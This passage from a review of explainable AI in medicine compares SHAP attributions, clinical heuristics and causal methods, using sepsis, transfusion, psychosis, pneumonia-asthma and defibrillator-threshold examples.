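3. If it is, does the patient have any other risk factor from a short list? If so, the patient goes to coronary care, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

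This is a fast-and-frugal tree, which *Active learning with human heuristics* defines as a tree with only a few questions, each asked once, that allows a decision after every question.

Additive weights can reproduce this tree's decisions. If an ST change scores two points and a "yes" to each of the other questions scores one, everyone with at least two points goes to coronary care. But a doctor can't work out from the points which question to ask first or when to stop.

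SHAP values leave out the order as well. In this table, coronary care counts as 1, an ordinary bed as 0, and the baseline is a patient with three "no" answers:

| ST change, chest pain, other factor | Questions the doctor asks | Decision | SHAP values, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 1 | Coronary care | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Yes, no, no | 1 | Coronary care | 1, 0, 0 |
| No, yes, yes | 3 | Coronary care | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

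The first patient goes to coronary care because of the ECG, and the doctor never asks the other two questions. SHAP still gives those two answers a third of the credit, because they would have led to the same decision if the ECG had been normal. The scores correctly describe how the tree's output depends on its inputs, but not how the doctor reached the decision. The second patient goes to coronary care by the same single step but has different scores.

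Weights fitted to data can differ further from the tree's logic, because several mildly reassuring findings may together outweigh an alarming one. In the tree, no other finding can cancel an ST change.

Matching an explanation to a doctor's heuristic is also risky, because heuristics can be wrong and a close match may reinforce their errors. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* warns that bias begins to appear when clinicians become slightly more familiar with their rules of thumb.

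### Treatment advice for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure may fall dangerously low. Doctors usually give intravenous fluids first, typically about 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, and add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, if the pressure does not recover. Here too, treatment may stop after the first step, since a patient who responds to fluids may never need vasopressors.

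Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians used advice from the AI Clinician, a well-known model for sepsis treatment. They rebuilt the model with the records of 18,143 patients. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states based on vital signs and laboratory values. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses it estimates will do most to prevent death.

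Each clinician made decisions about four real patients from the records. They had no AI for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, a recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third, and a recommendation with a ranking of five alternative treatments for the fourth. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when the recommendation came with a SHAP chart than when it came alone. They also rated the AI's effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher.

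Seeing the AI's advice hardly changed their decisions. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42 per cent of the time in each of the three AI conditions, compared with 33 per cent when they had not seen it. With 24 decisions in each condition, the difference is about two decisions.

This is weak evidence against SHAP. The researchers picked cases in which the AI's advice differed from common practice, so low agreement was likely. Nobody knew the right treatment for these patients, so the study cannot show whether the explanations led to better or worse choices.

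The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud are more informative. Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Three followed either all of it or none of it, depending on how certain they were, and two always accepted at least some of it. Twelve, the largest group, negotiated. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or delay one treatment until they had seen the effect of the other.

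A single list of importance scores is poorly suited to negotiation, because the clinician wants separate reasons for the fluid, the vasopressor, the dose and the timing. Sivaraman and colleagues trained an additional classifier for each state to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and applied SHAP to that classifier. The resulting chart explained why a patient resembled others in the same state, but not why the AI recommended any part of the treatment for that state. One clinician asked why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice after finding no answer in the chart.

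Other objections came directly from the heuristic. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one clinician said. Another compared a recommended dose of 75 mL of fluid over four hours to sprinkling water on the patient. For a 70 kg patient, the usual first treatment would be about 2,100 mL. Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Feature attribution cannot suggest such an examination, because it scores only the inputs the model already has.

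### Measuring more than agreement

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) examined how AI advice with explanations affects what doctors prescribe. We can't judge that effect without knowing whether the advice was good.

Researchers can get around the lack of a known right answer in at least two ways. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, five experts in psychiatric drugs rated the treatments for each written case. Clinicians then saw advice to use either the antidepressant the experts rated best or the one they rated worst. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation of intensive care and counted advice as unsafe only if the dose of fluid or vasopressor was extremely high or low. This avoids arguments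 about small differences in dose, but it tests only errors that doctors should find relatively easy to catch.

That simulation used four kinds of explanation, including the five most important inputs and the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed. The mortality prediction is closer to what a prescriber wants to know, but it is still a model's output rather than evidence from a trial.

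A doctor must also be able to read the scores. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other providers. The tool was probably the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes as the first AI software that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised for identifying patients at risk of sepsis.

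The participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98 per cent). All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values, and in every assessment they reported that the values helped them better understand how the software had reached its result.

This is good evidence that clinicians can learn to read a SHAP display, and it suggests that such charts are not too technical for a ward. But the main outcomes were interpretation and self-reported understanding, not treatment decisions.

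### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested whether adding a clinical explanation to SHAP makes doctors more willing to accept advice from software. For each written case, 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery made a decision, saw the software's advice, and decided again. The advice was presented as a result alone, with SHAP, or with both SHAP and a clinical explanation.

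An invented example shows the difference between the last two formats. A SHAP chart might show a long bar for haemoglobin and a shorter one for the type of operation. A clinical explanation might add: "The patient is anaemic and this operation often causes heavy bleeding, so have two units of red cells ready." The explanation connects the two findings to a reason for acting, whereas a doctor who sees only the chart has to make that connection.

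The experiment measured acceptance with a score called weight of advice, which is 0 if a doctor ignores the software and 1 if the doctor adopts its answer.

| Format | Weight of advice | Trust (maximum 40) | Usability (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0.50 | 25.8 | 60.3 |
| Result with SHAP | 0.61 | 28.9 | 68.5 |
| Result with SHAP and clinical explanation | 0.73 | 31.0 | 72.7 |

SHAP alone raised all three averages, and the clinical explanation raised them further. The doctors' ratings for unnecessary complexity stayed at about 2 out of 5 even with the longer display. SHAP seems to have affected decisions more here than in the sepsis study, perhaps because the sepsis clinicians saw advice that conflicted with their usual practice. The weight of advice can also detect small changes in a prescription that a count of agreements would miss.

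The effect varied between groups of doctors. Among senior faculty, the weight of advice rose from 0.34 with only the result to 0.73 with the clinical explanation. Among doctors from surgical departments, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.67).

As with the estimates of fetal age, the weight of advice doesn't show whether the doctors moved in the right direction. The transfusion study's abstract lists acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability as outcomes, but not correctness. Trust, satisfaction and usability were all correlated with acceptance, but those correlations don't show whether doctors were right to accept the advice. To find out whether the clinical wording helps patients, researchers would have to include wrong advice and check whether doctors still moved towards it.

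The cause of the increase is also unclear, because the third format contained everything in the second plus text. Doctors may have responded to the clinical reasoning, to having more information, or to reading sentences instead of bars.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on* (2024) makes the last possibility plausible. In experiments with members of the public and medical students, participants seemed to understand and trust another attribution method more than SHAP. Once the researchers controlled for format, only the text version of the other method did better than a SHAP chart. They concluded that format was often more important than content. Repeating the transfusion experiment with one group shown the SHAP scores as plain sentences, without any clinical reasoning, could separate the effect of the text format from that of the clinical reasoning.

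### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto about imagined warning systems. The clinicians wanted to know which inputs determined a prediction, mainly to compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. This is a point in favour of feature attribution, and it suggests that clinicians who ask for an explanation do not necessarily want it to look like a heuristic.

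Clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was, which changes in the patient had led to the alarm, and whether the model's reasoning resembled evidence-based practice. One senior emergency doctor said that staff would be "nervous" about an unexplained discrepancy between a model and the current protocol. In intensive care, where there is little time to act, clinicians did not find examples of similar patients useful.

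Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed actionability as one criterion for an explanation, meaning that it should inform what the clinician does next, such as checking on the patient or ordering a test. For example, age may be the most important input to a prediction, but highlighting it doesn't help if doctors would do the same for patients of any age.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians. The model predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The explanations were feature attributions from Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals, and rules such as "if lactate was above 1.4 and heart rate above 92, then high risk". When a rule's conditions hold, changing the other inputs is unlikely to change the prediction.

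Attributions did better on every measure, which suggests that clinicians did not simply prefer the explanations most like heuristics, which were the rules. On a scale from −2 to 2, the clinicians' average agreement that an explanation had increased their trust in the model was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also led them to make the most changes to their own rankings of the important signs.

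One reason may be that the rules resembled clinical heuristics only in form. A method that searches for conditions sufficient for the model's output can produce combinations no doctor would use as a rule, such as a lactate value from one time and a heart rate from five hours later. The result is therefore evidence against showing clinicians computer-generated rules of this kind, but weaker evidence against explanations that follow an established clinical sequence.

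The differences in trust and understanding were also small, and most were no longer statistically significant when the clinicians rated each type of explanation at the end. All five cases were realistic high-risk patients whom the model had correctly flagged, so the study could not show which explanation would help a clinician reject a false alarm. Brown and colleagues recommend making attribution the main explanation and offering the others alongside it. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types together, and 30 wanted only the few most important inputs.

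Heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also strongly supported SHAP charts, although some needed a short introduction to the axis labels. They asked for normal ranges or thresholds beside the bars. With these, a doctor could see both that potassium had raised the score and whether it was abnormal.

### From words to symptoms

Another way to bring attributions closer to clinical reasoning is to combine scores for small inputs into categories that doctors use. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, did this for interviews that assess a young person's risk of psychosis. A standard SHAP chart of an interview lists isolated words, which tell a psychiatrist very little. CHiRPE instead follows the 15 groups of symptoms that the interview covers, such as unusual ideas of guilt:

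1. The software divides the transcript by symptom, using the interviewer's standard questions.
2. A language model rewrites each part as a short summary in the third person.
3. A classifier labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and a majority vote decides the label for the whole interview.
4. SHAP scores the words in the summaries, and the software combines the scores for each symptom into one bar.

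Twenty-eight clinical experts rated how easily they could interpret the results, from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the word chart 2.18 and the symptom chart 3.71. They gave the highest average rating, 4.32, to the symptom chart accompanied by a written account from a second language model.

Dividing by symptom also improved the classifier. With one of the three networks, dividing and summarising together raised specificity from 40 to 81 per cent, while sensitivity fell from 96 to 93 per cent. Fitting a system to clinical concepts can therefore make it more accurate as well as easier to read.

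The symptom bars still omit information that a clinician might expect. Positive and negative scores within a symptom can cancel out, so a short bar may mean that the symptom had no influence or that it contained strong evidence in both directions. The majority vote also gives a summary that the classifier barely labels high-risk the same weight as one it labels high-risk with near certainty. The longest bar therefore does not necessarily mark the symptom that decided the final label.

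### Plausible without being faithful

The main objection to explanations that fit clinical reasoning is that they may match that reasoning more closely than they match how the model works. For example, each of CHiRPE's written accounts includes a quotation from the person interviewed, but the classifier's input was only the third-person summary. A psychiatrist may therefore find an account convincing because of a quotation that the classifier did not use.

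Fong and colleagues also tested a more faithful alternative, which shows the sentence with the highest average SHAP score from the summary given to the classifier. Their example for guilt is "They admit to constantly dwelling on past problems, which significantly impact their daily life." The experts rated this format 4.25, only 0.07 below the best rating, so an explanation can stay close to the model's input without losing much clinical appeal. It can still mislead if the language model summarised the interview badly, because the classifier's input would then be wrong too.

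Choosing an explanation method by its clinical appeal creates the same risk earlier in development. Sivaraman and colleagues note that their combination of classifier and SHAP gave more "clinically sensible" explanations than the alternatives they tried. That is a reasonable way to design a readable chart, but it would also favour a method that hides a model's strange behaviour. Clinicians can make a similar mistake, as when one heart specialist approved of a SHAP chart because its top-ranked input "matches what I would have guessed". The specialist would probably have been less approving of a chart that accurately showed how a faulty model worked.

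Developers can test a clinical explanation against the model. If the model recommends two units of blood and the explanation is anaemia, the developer can enter a normal haemoglobin and rerun the model. If it still recommends two units, either something else was enough to produce the recommendation or the model did not use the haemoglobin at all. The developer can distinguish these possibilities by changing the other inputs, both separately and together with the haemoglobin.

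Another safeguard is to prevent the language model from writing the explanation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant in which a language model interprets the user's question and selects a calculation, such as SHAP or a counterfactual. The software then displays the result through fixed templates, and the language model never sees it. The model can still choose the wrong calculation, but it cannot change a number or invent a reason. The templates also reproduce any fault in the attribution. The study had only five participants, so it provides little evidence about whether clinicians benefit.

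Developers can avoid the problem more completely by using a heuristic as the model. In a fast-and-frugal tree, a patient's path through the questions is both the explanation and the calculation, so the two cannot differ. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* reports trees of this kind for predicting delirium after surgery from routine hospital data. When several trees performed similarly, the researchers preferred the one that needed the fewest signs. A heuristic can replace a more complex model only where a few signs predict the outcome well enough. A tree that merely imitates the complex model can still give a different answer for a particular patient, because it is a separate model.

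## Causal explanations and the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

An explanation can be faithful to the model and easy for a doctor to read, yet still support the wrong treatment. The best-known example comes from a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk, when asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression.

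Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 per cent died. The 46 inputs came from the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest radiograph findings. Their model adds up one curve for each input and ten terms for pairs of inputs, so a reader can inspect every part of it. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so they did not give up accuracy for readability.

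The new model also gave asthma a negative risk score. Caruana and colleagues explain that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspect a similar cause. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

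This is good evidence for showing developers and medical experts how a model uses each input, because they could see the faults and repair them by deleting or redrawing a curve. The intensive care explanation is less certain than people often assume. None of the 46 inputs records treatment, so these data could not confirm it.

### A correct score and the wrong decision

A hypothetical hospital shows why the asthma score is dangerous:

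| Patients | Care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care, which they all received | 5% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward, which they all received | 10% |
| With asthma | Ordinary ward, which none of them received | 15% |

Suppose a model with asthma as its only input predicts a risk of 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 10 per cent for those without. If one patient in ten has asthma, the average predicted risk is 9.5 per cent, so for a patient with asthma, SHAP gives asthma −4.5 percentage points. This describes the model's computation correctly, and so does the counterfactual explanation "without asthma the predicted risk would be 10 per cent".

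If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6 per cent, the patient with asthma goes home and loses the intensive care that made the risk low. Assuming that home is no safer than the ward, the true risk for such a patient rises to at least 15 per cent, which means at least ten extra deaths for every 100 of these patients.

A causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, shows the error. One arrow runs from asthma directly to death, because asthma makes the pneumonia worse. Two others run from asthma to intensive care and from intensive care to death. On the ward, asthma raises the risk of death from 10 to 15 per cent. Intensive care then lowers it to 5 per cent. The model captures only the net effect, a reduction of 5 percentage points.

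Deleting the asthma term does not fully repair the model. In this example, the patient's predicted risk rises to the average of 9.5 per cent, still well below 15 per cent. An expert could redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but would need evidence from elsewhere to decide by how much.

In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the actual death rate for patients with asthma under that care is 5 per cent.

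### Observed risk and risk under an action

Causal inference has separate notation for the two risks:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=0.05,\qquad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},\,do(\text{ward}))=0.15$$

The first is the observed risk among patients with asthma, whatever care they received. The second is the risk if all of them were sent to the ward, where *do* means that someone sets the treatment. The earlier claim about lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL came from confusing these two kinds of risk.

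Estimating the risk under an action from hospital records requires at least three assumptions. The action must be well defined, so that "ward care" means the same for past patients and the new one. Some patients of the same kind must have received each treatment. This fails in the example because no patient with asthma stayed on the ward, so no amount of data from that hospital could reveal the 15 per cent. Finally, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes decisions that meet this condition as "as-if" randomised, and warns that the assumption can fail when the decision-maker used unrecorded information.

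Suppose that a second hospital keeps most of its mild asthma cases on the ward, along with a few severe ones when intensive care is full. On the ward, 3 per cent of the mild cases and 18 per cent of the severe ones die. Because most of the ward patients are mild cases, the ward looks very safe for people with asthma. If 80 per cent of all patients with asthma are severe cases, the risk with everyone on the ward would be

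$$0.8\times18\%+0.2\times3\%=15\%$$

This adjustment works only if the hospital recorded severity. If a doctor judged severity at the bedside but didn't write it down, the risk estimated from the records would be closer to 3 per cent, and no one could detect the mistake from them.

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call these assumptions strong and untestable. They add that treatments that change over time require repeated measurements of everything that influences each new decision. The predictions are also hard to check because each patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment given.

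They still reject the view that non-causal models are futile or harmful. If a model shows that a patient is at high risk under current care, a doctor can reasonably offer an additional treatment that works on average. This is a fair defence of most risk scores, but it doesn't cover the asthma case, where a low predicted risk becomes the reason to withdraw the care that kept the risk low.

### Predicting risk with and without treatment

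Models for prediction under intervention estimate a patient's risk under each available action. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed several such models for heart disease and stroke and applied them to the records of 4 million people in the UK. They note that ordinary models commonly give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient with the wrong sign, so that the drugs appear to raise the risk. This probably happens because doctors prescribe the drugs to people already at higher risk. The pneumonia model made the opposite error, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk.

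The simplest remedy is to fix the drug's coefficient at a causal value taken, for example, from trials. This works at the first visit but can fail at the next. Suppose a patient has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a ten-year risk of 10 per cent, and the drug reduces risk by 20 per cent entirely by lowering blood pressure. At the first visit, the model correctly predicts a risk of 8 per cent with the drug. At the next visit, the patient's pressure is 130, and the model counts the drug's benefit twice. It lowers the risk to 8 per cent for the better pressure and then by another 20 per cent for the drug, which gives 6.4 per cent.

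Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to enter the pre-treatment blood pressure of 140. To handle many treatments, they also built a model that estimates how each one changes risk factors such as blood pressure, and how those changes affect disease. They assumed that a drug and a diet that lower blood pressure equally prevent the same amount of disease through that reduction. Fixing so many coefficients made the predictions less accurate, with an average gap of about 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Using an ordinary model for the first visit and the causal one only for later changes reduced the gap to 0.1 percentage points.

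These figures measure predictions under the treatments people received, so they do not verify the predicted effect of a treatment someone didn't take. That predicted effect is only as reliable as the trial results and causal graph used to estimate it.

Few clinical models are designed to do even this much. *Beyond pCR Prediction*, a 2026 review of AI for breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery, ranks models by their claimed purpose. The first level is predicting the response to a fixed treatment, and the next is comparing treatments. All the response models it appraised were at the first level. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, also from 2026, reports that most available models estimate prognosis under the care patients actually received.

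### Accurate models that harm patients

An accurate prediction can cause harm even when its explanation agrees with medical knowledge. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reduces its use of palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer by reserving it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival, so the hospital stops treating patients who have them. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones who benefited from it.

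With invented survival figures and two groups of equal size, the result looks like this:

| Who receives radiotherapy | Six-month survival, slow-growing | Six-month survival, fast-growing | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 0.70 |

Of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 who would otherwise have lived die within six months because of the new policy. But the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would count the policy as a success.

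Attribution would not reveal the problem here. It would correctly show that fast growth lowered the predicted survival, and any oncologist would agree. Nothing in this case looks wrong, whereas Caruana's team noticed the asthma term because it contradicted what doctors know.

A model's AUROC can also fall when its use benefits patients. Suppose a hospital uses the model to identify high-risk patients and starts giving them an effective preventive drug they previously went without. Fewer of them fall ill, so their illness rate moves closer to that of other patients. The model's AUROC falls as a result, and the hospital might withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

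Calibration can't show whether a model has helped or harmed patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has changed no treatment that affects the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 per cent of them now survive. This poor calibration shows that something has changed, but the model would also be poorly calibrated if survival had risen to 70 per cent.

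Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes/no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They also show that a policy of treating high-risk patients is not self-fulfilling if the treatment helps everyone. The greatest danger is therefore in withholding treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO (a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body) to patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. If the technology improved, nobody would discover that the excluded patients could now survive. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

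### Ranking diseases by what curing them would change

Diagnostic software can also treat correlation as cause. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, describe an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many such patients have emphysema, so software that ranks diseases by probability may put it near the top, although emphysema is unlikely to have caused these symptoms and angina is a better diagnosis.

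Richens and colleagues instead rank each disease by its expected disablement, the number of the patient's symptoms that would be expected to disappear if someone cured that disease alone. For a single symptom *S* and disease *D*, this is

$$P(S=\text{absent}\mid S=\text{present},\,do(D=\text{absent}))$$

The formula combines the observed fact that a patient has the symptom with the hypothetical that the disease was cured. Calculating it requires a model of how diseases produce symptoms. The model used here assumes that each of a patient's diseases has some probability of triggering a symptom, independently of the others, and that one disease is enough to cause it.

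Suppose a patient has chest pain and that, before taking the pain into account, the chance of emphysema is 60 per cent and the chance of angina is 10 per cent. In this simplified example, emphysema never causes chest pain, angina causes it in 80 per cent of cases, and other causes produce it in 10 per cent of patients. The prior probability of chest pain is then 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.008 = 0.172.

| Disease | Probability, given chest pain | Probability that curing it would remove the pain |
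|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.60 | 0 |
| Angina | 0.1 × 0.82 / 0.172 = 0.48 | 0.08 × 0.9 / 0.172 = 0.42 |

The value of 0.42 for angina is lower than 0.48 because some patients with angina have chest pain from another cause, which would remain after the cure.

The researchers tested the method on 1,671 written cases and compared it with 44 doctors, each of whom diagnosed at least 50 of them. Each answer was a list of possible diseases, and it counted as correct if it included the true one. The software's list had to be the same length as the doctor's. The doctors averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, the ordinary ranking by probability 72.5 per cent and the counterfactual ranking 77.3 per cent. The counterfactual ranking did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors.

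Both rankings used the same disease model, so the gain came entirely from the change in ranking method. The counterfactual ranking placed the true disease higher than the ordinary ranking did in 24.7 per cent of cases and lower in 1.9 per cent. The advantage was greatest for rare diseases, although in 2021 the researchers corrected their table of results by rarity. Accuracy for the top-ranked disease improved by only 2.5 per cent, so the method mainly improved the rest of the list.

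The test probably favours the causal method somewhat. The case writers chose a disease and then described a patient with it, so the correct answer was always the cause of the symptoms. A real patient may also have emphysema that needs treatment, even if it did not cause today's chest pain. On the other hand, the doctors could read case notes that the software did not receive. The study did not test whether doctors diagnose better with the software's help.

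### Shapley values with a causal graph

Causal Shapley values add a graph to the attribution itself. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but define the value of a set of known inputs *S* as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

The software simulates a real-world change that sets the known inputs to the patient's values. It then lets the effects spread to the other inputs and averages the model's output. Interventional Shapley values are calculated as if no input affected another.

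The earlier example of two creatinine results that always agree shows the difference. The model used the laboratory result and ignored the bedside one. Compare it with a model that uses only potassium, for patients in whom kidney failure always causes high potassium and nothing else does. Half of the patients have kidney failure, and the output is 1 if potassium is high and 0 otherwise. For a patient with high values, the ignored input gets:

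| Input that the model ignores | Conditional | Interventional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside creatinine, which does not affect the laboratory result | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidney failure, which raises the potassium | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The data have the same pattern in both cases, and only the graph distinguishes them. The causal values assign credit to kidney failure, as a doctor would, but none to the unused bedside test. They can also separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other inputs, and all of the credit for kidney failure is indirect.

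Heskes and colleagues call the requirement for a complete causal model "hardly realistic", so their method works with an incomplete one. The user puts the inputs into a rough causal order, such as age before kidney function before potassium, and states whether inputs at the same level are related because of a shared cause or because they affect each other. The software estimates the rest from the training data. Heskes and colleagues demonstrated the method on bicycle rentals and left it to later studies to test whether people find the explanations useful.

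A causal Shapley value still explains the model's prediction, not the patient's outcome. In the asthma model, it remains −4.5 percentage points because having asthma lowers the predicted risk. If intensive care were also an input, the method could in principle show that the reduction came through the treatment. But it would need data on patients with asthma who were treated on the ward, and the hospital in the example has none.

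### Scans, records and simulated treatments

Scans make it harder to predict the effect of treatment from multimodal data. A scan from before treatment may help, because it can show the signs of severity that led the doctor to choose intensive care. A scan from afterwards may already show the benefit of the treatment, and adjusting for it would hide part of that benefit, a problem similar to the one lower blood pressure caused in the heart-disease model. A radiograph can also show the treatment itself, such as a chest tube. Developers therefore need to know when each scan was taken as well as what it shows.

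Medical world models, a recent approach, simulate a patient's next state from the current state and a proposed action. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that simulating an action is different from estimating its causal effect. Estimating the effect requires a precise definition of it, defensible assumptions about why patients received their treatments, and validation against clinical evidence. Without these, the output is a comparison for clinicians to review, not a treatment recommendation. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) adds that a single predicted value can hide the fact that the model is extrapolating beyond the patients in its training data. The pneumonia model would be extrapolating in this way if it predicted outcomes for asthma patients treated on the ward.

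*PerCaM-Health* (2026) goes further by learning from health data a causal graph for each patient that changes over time. It can then simulate the effects of setting one measurement to a new value. The paper describes the result as "a model-based counterfactual contrast, not a randomized clinical effect estimate". That distinction could easily be lost on a ward display.

### Disputed graphs

All these methods depend on a causal graph that is often unknown or disputed. Even the asthma case has another possible explanation. In the slides for *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) notes that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If early treatment accounted for the whole difference and intensive care added nothing, patients with asthma would have a risk of about 5 per cent on the ward too, instead of 15. Both explanations fit the observed death rates of 5 and 10 per cent, but withholding intensive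 care is dangerous only if that care lowers the risk.

Data from more patients would not resolve this. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, point out that different causal graphs can produce identical data and still imply different outcomes for the same person under another treatment, even when every variable is recorded. They therefore combine the predictions of all plausible graphs, using a network trained on simulated examples to do this quickly. They report that the network approximates the correct range of predictions when the data cannot identify the graph.

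This is more honest than picking one graph, but the weights depend on which graphs the developers considered plausible when they designed the simulations. The average can also mislead. If the two asthma explanations give risks of 5 and 15 per cent on the ward and are equally likely, the average is 10 per cent, which neither explanation supports. A clinician would learn more from seeing both risks and the reason for each.

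Another reply is that a partial graph may be enough, just as a rough causal ordering of the features can be enough for causal Shapley values. Disagreement over the graph also shows what to measure next. If the hospital recorded how soon patients arrived and where they were treated, it could compare patients with and without asthma who arrived equally early. A hospital that does without a graph still makes a causal assumption, because when it sends a patient home on a predicted risk of 5 per cent, it assumes that the risk will stay at 5 per cent at home.

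Randomised trials can avoid the dispute, although Caruana and colleagues note that randomising patients' care just to collect better training data is usually unethical. In their preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) instead recommend randomising which caregivers can use the model and comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients. Such a trial needs no causal graph, and it would detect the harm in both the asthma and the radiotherapy examples. It tests only one model used in one way, so a hospital that later changed the threshold for sending patients home could not rely on the result.

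## Explanations tied to guideline thresholds in heart and eye disease

Guidelines set thresholds for many treatment decisions, and randomised trials support some of these thresholds. An explanation can therefore compare the patient's measurement with the threshold instead of ranking the model's inputs. One example is the implantable defibrillator, which stops a dangerous heart rhythm with an electrical pulse. Doctors decide whether to recommend one based largely on the left ventricular ejection fraction, the percentage of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat.

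In the United States, Guideline Central's *ACC AHA Heart Failure Guidelines 2022 Update* (2022) recommends a defibrillator for patients who have an ejection fraction of 35 per cent or less and symptoms during ordinary or lighter activity. For patients without such symptoms, the limit is 30 per cent. Patients must also be on drug treatment, at least 40 days past any heart attack, and likely to live for more than a year. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) still gave 35 per cent as the limit in August 2026.

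A heatmap is little help with this decision. A ventricle that holds 150 mL when full and 96 mL after contracting has an ejection fraction of (150 − 96)/150 = 36 per cent. If 99 mL remains, the ejection fraction is 34 per cent. The heatmap would colour the ventricle in both cases, and nobody could see the 3 mL difference in it.

### A measured 36 per cent

Software could instead show how far the patient is from the threshold and how reliable the measurement is. For a measured 36 per cent with an average error of about 4 percentage points, the display might contain:

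| Item | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Measured ejection fraction | 36% |
| Threshold for a patient with symptoms | 35% or less (US guideline, 2022) |
| Margin | 1 point above the threshold |
| Likely range of an expert's reading | 26 to 46% |
| Chance that an expert would read 35% or less | About 42% |
| Conditions to check in the record | Symptoms, drug treatment, date of any heart attack, life expectancy |

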